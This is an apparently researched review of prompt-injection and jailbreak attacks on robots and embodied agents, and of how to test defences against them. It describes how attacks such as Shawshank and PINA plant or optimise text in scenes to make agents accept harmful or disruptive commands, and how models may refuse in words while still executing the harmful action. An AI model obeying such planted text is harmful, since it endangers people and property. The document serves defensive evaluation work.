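In *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) used text in simulated scenes to make agents harm people, break objects or damage themselves. They call this combination of prompt injection and jailbreaking an indirect environmental jailbreak.

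Their attacker can write on a surface or project text onto it, but can't talk to the agent or see its system prompt. Li and colleagues argue that existing jailbreaks fit this setting badly:

- Chatbot jailbreaks mostly aim at harmful text and don't use the objects in a scene.
- Strings optimised with a model's gradients stop working when they become part of the scene.
- Many readable jailbreaks are too long for a wall and become ineffective when shortened.

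The program, Shawshank, starts with information about the scene, then combines and mutates templates. A language model rewrites the results, and the program rejects texts that are too long or stray too far from the attacker's goal. A surrogate vision-language model then produces a plan, and an evaluator scores the attack's harm and success. Once the score is high enough, another model suggests where to put the text.

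Li and colleagues formally define a jailbreak as successful if the agent's safety filter accepts a harmful instruction from text in the scene when the user has given no instruction. This is easier than a typical prompt injection because the agent has no user task to follow instead. They also define a denial-of-service attack, in which the text makes the agent reject a legitimate task.

In tests on 3,957 combinations of tasks and scenes, Shawshank's attack success rate (ASR) was between 1.1 and 12.5 times as high as those of eleven existing methods. It was 2.5 times as high as that of one *BADROBOT* attack, which had an ASR of 30%.

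Shawshank worked on all six models in the study. On Qwen3-VL, it had a jailbreak attack success rate of 75% and reduced successful planning of legitimate tasks by 76.67%. On GPT-4o, the figures were 59% and 56.60%. Li and colleagues ran all of these experiments in simulation, so they didn't test whether the text would be legible through a physical camera.

### Does an attack need to know the task?

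The four studies give the attacker different knowledge and use different criteria, so their success rates can't be ranked against each other:

| Study | What the attacker knows | What counts as success | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues | The task and system prompt, and the model's answers to test queries | The model makes the attacker's decision | 51–91% on unseen images |
| Ling and colleagues | The system's name, but not the user's request | The output contains the attacker's word | 16–98% in simulation, 80–98% on a vehicle |
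| Li and colleagues | The scene, but not the model or system prompt | The agent accepts a harmful instruction | 59% on GPT-4o, 75% on Qwen3-VL |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | The kind of task, but not the exact command | The plan uses the attacker's item and basket | 5–29% |

The high success rates reported by Ling and colleagues are compatible with the case for specialised attacks. Although one printed instruction worked for many different requests, the attack was adapted to the target in other ways. The instruction included the system's name, which mattered a great deal in a small preliminary test. Four models were asked to count traffic lights in an image containing an instruction to give a different answer. Two followed the instruction when it included no name, none did when it included the wrong name, and all four did when it included the right one.

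The attacker's goal also suited almost any task, because the text in the examples was an instruction to answer "no" or to stop. A navigation agent can stop regardless of its destination, and the vehicle's list of actions included a stop command. The model could therefore easily turn the instruction into a valid command, a step at which many chatbot attacks on robots fail.

The success criterion was also loose. An attack would count as successful if the response quoted the attacker's word while refusing to obey it, or if the word was "stop" and the robot stopped for an ordinary reason.

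Other goals require the attacker to know more about the user's request. To mislead the police drone, the attacker had to know which department's car it was looking for. In the sorting study, the attacker's new rules worked only when the user's command had stated a rule. Knowing the request therefore seems to matter more for hijacking an agent than for disrupting it.

Attackers can also tailor a sign to the wrong thing, as the landing signs made for single camera views show. An effective sign has to suit the robot's decisions and available actions, and still work when the image changes. Researchers could test how much knowing the request helps by showing one robot signs written with and without that knowledge, and measuring its movements for goals ranging from stopping to fetching a particular object. They should also use newer models, since none of these four studies tested one released in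 2026.

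## Testing defences when generic attacks are weak

A developer has to attack a defence to find out whether it works, and the choice of attack can decide the result. In a hypothetical example, fixed templates divert an undefended delivery robot in 20% of runs, and attacks adapted to its task and commands divert it in 75%. The developer adds a warning about untrusted text to the system prompt and repeats both tests.

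| Attack | No defence | With defence | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 20% | 2% | 90% |
| Adapted attacks | 75% | 69% | 8% |

A developer who ran only the first test would report that the defence stops nine attacks in ten, even though an attacker who had studied the robot would still succeed in more than two thirds of runs.

The templates make the defence look better than it is, partly because they already failed 80% of the time without it, for reasons such as using commands the robot doesn't have. If they always failed, a defence that does nothing would get a perfect score. The templates also repeat a few well-known phrases that a warning or a filter can easily catch, while an adapted attack may read like an ordinary safety notice.

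Averaging the two kinds of attack together doesn't solve the problem, because the developer can change the headline figure by changing the mix. With 90 templates and 10 adapted attacks, the defence cuts the overall rate from 25.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 66%. With 50 of each, the same defence cuts it from 47.5% to 35.5%, a reduction of 25%.

This has happened with software agents. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks revised for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences change only the prompt. One marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences,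 while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power to find out whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. An attacker who can only put up a sign and watch a robot drive past gets far fewer tries, but could practise on a simulator first, as in the PINA attack.

### Early defences for a mobile robot

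The first defences for robots faced much weaker attacks. Zhang, Braunl and colleagues (2024), in *SafeEmbodAI*, protected a simulated mobile robot that GPT-4o directed towards a red can. Their framework has three parts:

- A warning in the system prompt tells the model that the operator's instruction may come from an attacker.
- A record of the last commands and their results goes into the next prompt.
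- A rule outside the model checks each movement before the robot makes it.

The researchers wrote the injections by hand and added them to the operator's instruction at some steps. One injection made the robot turn away when it saw its target.

A run scored 1 if the robot reached the can. A run that ended in a timeout or a collision earned partial credit for the steps the robot had taken, with less credit after a collision. These are the average scores:

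| Obstacles | Clean, no framework | Attacked, no framework | Clean, framework | Attacked, framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Static | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Moving | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise a 267% improvement under attack with both kinds of obstacle, from 0.12 to 0.44. However, the framework also more than doubled the clean score in that setting, so the robot had become a better navigator. The improvement can be split into two factors:

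attacked score (0.44 / 0.12) = clean score (0.64 / 0.30) × share kept under attack (0.69 / 0.40)

The total factor is 3.67. Better navigation accounts for a factor of 2.13 and protection from the attack for 1.72.

With moving obstacles, none of the attacked robots without the framework reached the can, so their score of 0.25 consists entirely of partial credit. This makes the same calculation hard to interpret. Under attack, the robot kept 41% of its clean score with the framework and 71% without it, which would suggest that the framework made it more vulnerable. A count of completed missions would have been clearer. The study tested the framework's three parts only in combination, so the memory of past commands may have had more effect than the warning.

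In a later study of a similar robot, Zhang and colleagues added much the same warning and asked the model to state whether each instruction was an attack. They compared two kinds of hand-written injection. The first was obviously harmful, such as an order to drive into a wall. The second was a plausible instruction that conflicted with the robot's task and referred to what the camera might show, which makes it closer to an adapted attack.

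| Injection | Detected without defence | Detected with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously harmful | 19–33% | 21–40% |
| Plausible | 0% | 13–54% |

The ranges cover different attack frequencies. The warning helped the model notice plausible injections, but at best the model still missed about half of them. The warning also improved the robot's mission score less under these attacks than under the obvious ones.

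The paper's overall improvement of 30.8% is an average of relative changes in detection measures, the mission score, token use and response time, with increases in the last two counted as worse. It is not a fall in ASR. Each change is divided by the value without the defence. For plausible injections, all the detection measures were zero without the defence, so the formula would divide by zero. The detection part of the 30.8% can therefore only describe the obvious attacks.

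### A reminder that stopped perhaps one attack

PINA is a better test because it optimises its injections on a navigation agent. Liu and colleagues tested it against a self-reminder, a defence from work on ChatGPT jailbreaks. The reminder puts a phrase before each instruction to reinforce the agent's original goal. PINA's ASR on NavGPT with GPT-3.5 fell from 75.0% to 68.8%. If these rates come from 16 trials each, as the study's other indoor results suggest, the reminder stopped one attack.

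The reminder improved some route measures much more than others. PINA had lowered nDTW, the similarity to the reference route, from 37.95 to 29.96. The reminder raised it to 36.08, recovering 77% of the loss, but recovered only 18% of the loss in success weighted by path length (SPL). The average route also shortened from 9.1 to 6.1 metres, so some robots may have stayed closer to the reference route just because they stopped sooner.

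Liu and colleagues call the reminder an adaptive defence, but they don't report revising PINA to get round it. They also give no results with the reminder in place for the four template families or for clean runs. The reminder might have stopped every template, and so looked very effective, or it might have stopped none.

### Comparing what a robot writes with what it does

The *BADROBOT* study tested defences against jailbreaks that Zhang and colleagues had written for robots. A model can refuse in its reply while still issuing the harmful command. The researchers exploited this mismatch, so an obvious defence is to check whether the reply and the command match. Their program uses a language model to represent the reply and the list of actions numerically. It then compares each part of one with each part of the other and combines the similarities into a consistency score.

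They also tried fine-tuning the model on experience from a virtual environment to improve its understanding of physical consequences. The table shows how often prompts led to malicious actions on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model.

| Attack | No defence | Consistency check | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Fictional scene | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
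| Demand for a complete action | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Harm described as ordinary movements | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The consistency check reduced attack success by 22% on average, with reductions ranging from 3% to 42% depending on the attack. It worked best against the attack that makes the model refuse in words but comply in action, which is the mismatch it looks for. It worked worst against harm described as ordinary movements, where the reply and the action agree. Even that 3% reduction is doubtful, because the study's main results give a success rate of 0.58 for this attack on the same model with no defence.

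A prompt injection would probably pass the check too. If a notice causes the kitchen robot to put the bread in the bin, the robot may announce that it is doing so and then do it, so its statement and its action match.

Fine-tuning helped against the disguised movements but made two of the other attacks more effective. Zhang and colleagues attribute this increase partly to a loss of language ability and safety training. A developer who tested only the disguised movements would have reported an 18% reduction and missed the increase in the effectiveness of those two attacks.

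The public jailbreaks from the same study would have been useless for this comparison because most of them worked so rarely on a robot that a defence could not have lowered their success rate by much.

Zhang and colleagues also report that VisProg, a system made of separate modules for jobs such as object detection and image segmentation, was less susceptible to their attacks. They think this is because each module validates its own part of the task. The idea is promising, but the tests covered image editing and labelling objects in images, so they provide little evidence about robots. A system may also seem robust simply because it has few harmful actions available.

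### Averages hide the best attack

In their sorting experiment, Samarakoon and colleagues tested defences against both vague labels and notes tailored to the baskets. A warning to ignore text in the scene reduced the attack success rate from 27.0% to 6.7% on GPT-4o, from 29.4% to 0.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 5.0% to zero on Qwen3-VL-32B.

The 6.7% is an average over 20 notes and three versions of the user's command. When the command stated a sorting rule, GPT-4o still obeyed two of the notes every time despite the warning. One was a plain ban on the correct basket, and the other was a notice that the basket was out of use. With that command, these two notes account for 60 of the roughly 120 attacks that got past the warning. The warning would not have stopped an attacker who knew the command and picked either note.

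The five vague labels make the average look even better, because they never worked even without a defence. Excluding them raises GPT-4o's ASR to 36% without the warning and about 9% with it. Samarakoon and colleagues didn't optimise any notes against the defences and left this for future work.

### Protections that don't depend on wording

How well a warning, a phrase filter or a classifier trained on known injections works depends on how the attacker words the injection. Other defences limit what injected text can make the agent do, regardless of the wording.

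The simplest defence is to remove the text, though this leaves the robot unable to read anything. Samarakoon and colleagues covered all the text they could detect in the camera image before the model received it, and none of the notes worked in 5,400 trials. Rewording a note won't help the attacker as long as the detector finds the text. But the attacker could try lettering that the detector misses and the model can still read, so even this defence needs an adaptive test.

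Tracking the source of an instruction is less drastic. In their survey of embodied-agent security, Liu and colleagues propose attaching a record to each piece of information, including where it came from, when, and what it may influence. Text on a wall could add to the robot's description of the room, but it couldn't change the user's goal. The kitchen robot would then refuse to follow a written notice to bin the bread, however official it sounded.

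Software outside the model has to enforce these permissions, for example by keeping text from the scene away from the module that sets goals. If the permissions are only written into the prompt, the model could ignore them as it can other instructions. The separate model calls for each robot in the simulated kitchen worked in a similar way, and revised injections rarely bypassed them.

Source tracking has trouble with false information. The sign that described a dangerous roof as safe didn't change the drone's goal of landing safely, and a notice about a faulty fridge doesn't change the goal of storing food. A robot allowed to use text in the scene as information can still be misled by it.

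### What action checks miss

A check just before execution can stop a harmful command, whatever caused it. The survey describes RoboGuard, which turns safety rules into formal logic and combines them with the state of the robot's surroundings, and SafeGate, which checks a task's conditions before the robot starts moving. Of the 61 defence studies in the survey, 46 cover the interface where plans become actions, while only 5 cover text and other meaningful content in the physical scene.

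The check in SafeEmbodAI is simple enough to show how such rules fail. Before the robot drives a distance d, the following condition has to hold for every direction θ within a certain angle of its heading:

l(θ) − |d| ≥ safety distance

Here l(θ) is the distance the laser sensor measures to the nearest obstacle in that direction. If a wall is 2 metres away and the safety distance is 0.3 metres, the robot may drive 1.5 metres but not 1.8. An injected command to drive into the wall will therefore fail even if the model follows it.

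But the rule treats every turn as safe, so it wouldn't block the injection that makes the robot turn away from its target without causing a collision. More generally, a safety rule can't separate wrong actions from right ones if both are harmless in themselves. For example, no safety rule would stop a robot from wrongly putting bread in a bin.

The check also depends on the sensor, so an attacker who can send false laser readings, as in Dorzhiev's experiment, could hide a wall from it. Liu and colleagues warn that a verifier can work perfectly and still approve a dangerous plan if an attacker has forged the state it relies on.

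Some systems use a language model as the judge, which covers cases nobody wrote a rule for, but text that misleads the planner may also mislead the judge. Samarakoon and colleagues had the same model review each plan in a separate call. The reviewer received the image with the note still in it, and the ASR on Gemini was 2.9%. Most of the successful attacks used notes that resembled safety or calibration notices. The simple warning worked better on that model, with an ASR of 0.3%.

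Finally, blocking commands can help an attacker who wants the mission to fail. SafeEmbodAI asks the model for a new command after a failed check and abandons the mission after a set number of failures. An injection that keeps producing forbidden commands would never cause a collision, but it would stop the robot from reaching its target.

### A test in five stages

A better test would use several kinds of attack, each with and without the defence:

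| Stage | What the tester does | Example for the kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Clean runs | Uses no injection | Put the groceries in the fridge |
| Fixed templates | Reuses chatbot wordings and fills in the goal | A standard override with the goal of breaking the mug |
| Reworded templates | Keeps the strategy but uses the robot's objects, commands and output format | The same override with the simulator's name for the mug |
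| Adapted attacks | Writes or optimises attacks for the undefended robot | A safety notice that gives a plausible reason to break the mug |
| Adaptive attacks | Revises the attacks with knowledge of the defence | A notice rewritten until the filter accepts it and the mug breaks |

The attacker's goals, the user's tasks and the position of the injected text should stay the same at every stage. The difference in results between fixed and reworded templates then shows how much the robot's vocabulary matters. If attacks reworded for the robot fail but adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around the defence, succeed, the defence works only while the attacker doesn't know about it.

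Testers should state a budget for adaptive attacks, such as 500 simulated runs for each goal. They should revise attacks in one set of scenes and measure the final versions in another, because a sign can be fitted too closely to the images used in the search. Both people and programs should attack the defence. In a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on one of the prompt-based defences and 178 on the other.

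For each run, the tester should record how far the attack got, from plan to physical outcome, and whether the user's task failed. Without a record of task failure, a defence that prevents hijacking by freezing the robot would look like a success. The tester should also record whether the robot resumes work after the defence intervenes.

Most of these runs can take place in a simulator. Liu and colleagues recommend a second level of testing with realistic sensor conditions and a third with a physical robot whose movements affect what it observes next. For hazardous tests, they advise safety cages, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop.

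### Signs the robot should obey

A robot that ignores all text will pass every test with malicious signs, but it may also drive onto a wet floor, wait at a broken lift or deliver the wrong medicine. Samarakoon and colleagues found that their defences didn't reduce correct sorting, but the sorting task didn't require the robot to read. They warn that the same defences could impair work with shelf labels, food packaging or medication.

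The test should therefore include legitimate signs that change what the robot ought to do. Each should have a malicious counterpart of similar size and length in the same place. For a delivery robot, one sign might say that the entrance has moved to the other side of the building, and its counterpart might tell the robot to leave the parcel at a stranger's door.

Suppose the undefended robot obeys 90% of legitimate signs and 75% of malicious ones. With a warning in the prompt, it obeys 30% of legitimate signs and 20% of malicious ones. The ASR has fallen by almost three quarters, but the gap between the two rates has also shrunk, from 15 percentage points to 10. The ASR fell mostly because the robot now ignores more signs of both kinds, rather than because it has become better at telling them apart.

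Sometimes the robot can't distinguish a genuine sign from an attacker's by the text alone, since an attacker can copy a real "out of order" sign exactly. The camera shows where the sign is, but not who put it there. A reasonable response might be to check the sign's claim, for example by querying the building's lift system or calling an operator. The test should count that as a correct response and record how long it took.

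### False alarms, delays and the number of runs

Small error rates add up because a robot consults its model many times in one mission. If a detector raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless readings, and a mission involves 30 independent readings, about 26% of clean missions will have at least one false alarm. If only one mission in a thousand is attacked, there will be about 260 missions with false alarms for every real attack. The false-alarm rate per reading does not make this obvious, so testers should also report the rate per mission.

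Defences can also create a safety problem by slowing a robot's responses. In the mobile-robot study by Zhang and colleagues, the defence increased response time by 23.9% on average, and responses in the slowest condition averaged 9.3 seconds. A robot that kept moving at one metre per second would travel more than nine metres in that time. Liu and colleagues suggest checking distances and other physical limits at every control step, while a slower language model reviews the plan less often.

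Smaller improvements take more runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 20% to 2% in the invented example, a tester would need roughly 50 runs with the defence and 50 without it. Detecting the fall from 75% to 69% would take about 900 of each, and few laboratories will run a physical robot 1,800 times for that.

If adapted attacks succeed in 69 of 100 defended runs, the 95% Wilson interval for their success rate is 59–77%. That is enough to reject the defence for most purposes, even if its exact benefit remains unknown. A result that favours the defence needs more care, because the true rate could still be as high as 19% if no attack succeeds in 16 runs, and almost 4% if none succeeds in 100.

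### Why fixed templates are still worth running

Fixed templates measure security poorly but are useful as a regression test, a routine check that an update hasn't brought back an old problem. They take almost no effort to run in a simulator, and because their wording doesn't change, a sudden rise in success points to a change in the robot. A developer could run them whenever the model, system prompt, text recognition or list of commands changes. On Dorzhiev's wheeled robot, changing only the model made a failing template succeed every time.

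A developer would need 59 independent runs, preferably spread over several wordings and scenes, to have a 95% chance of seeing a template succeed at least once if it works 5% of the time.

If a camera fault keeps the text from reaching the model, every template will fail and the robot will seem secure. Running the same templates through the same camera on a model known to obey them would reveal the fault. With this check in place, a template that newly succeeds against the robot is a good reason to hold back the update, but if none does, that only means the robot is ready for the harder tests.
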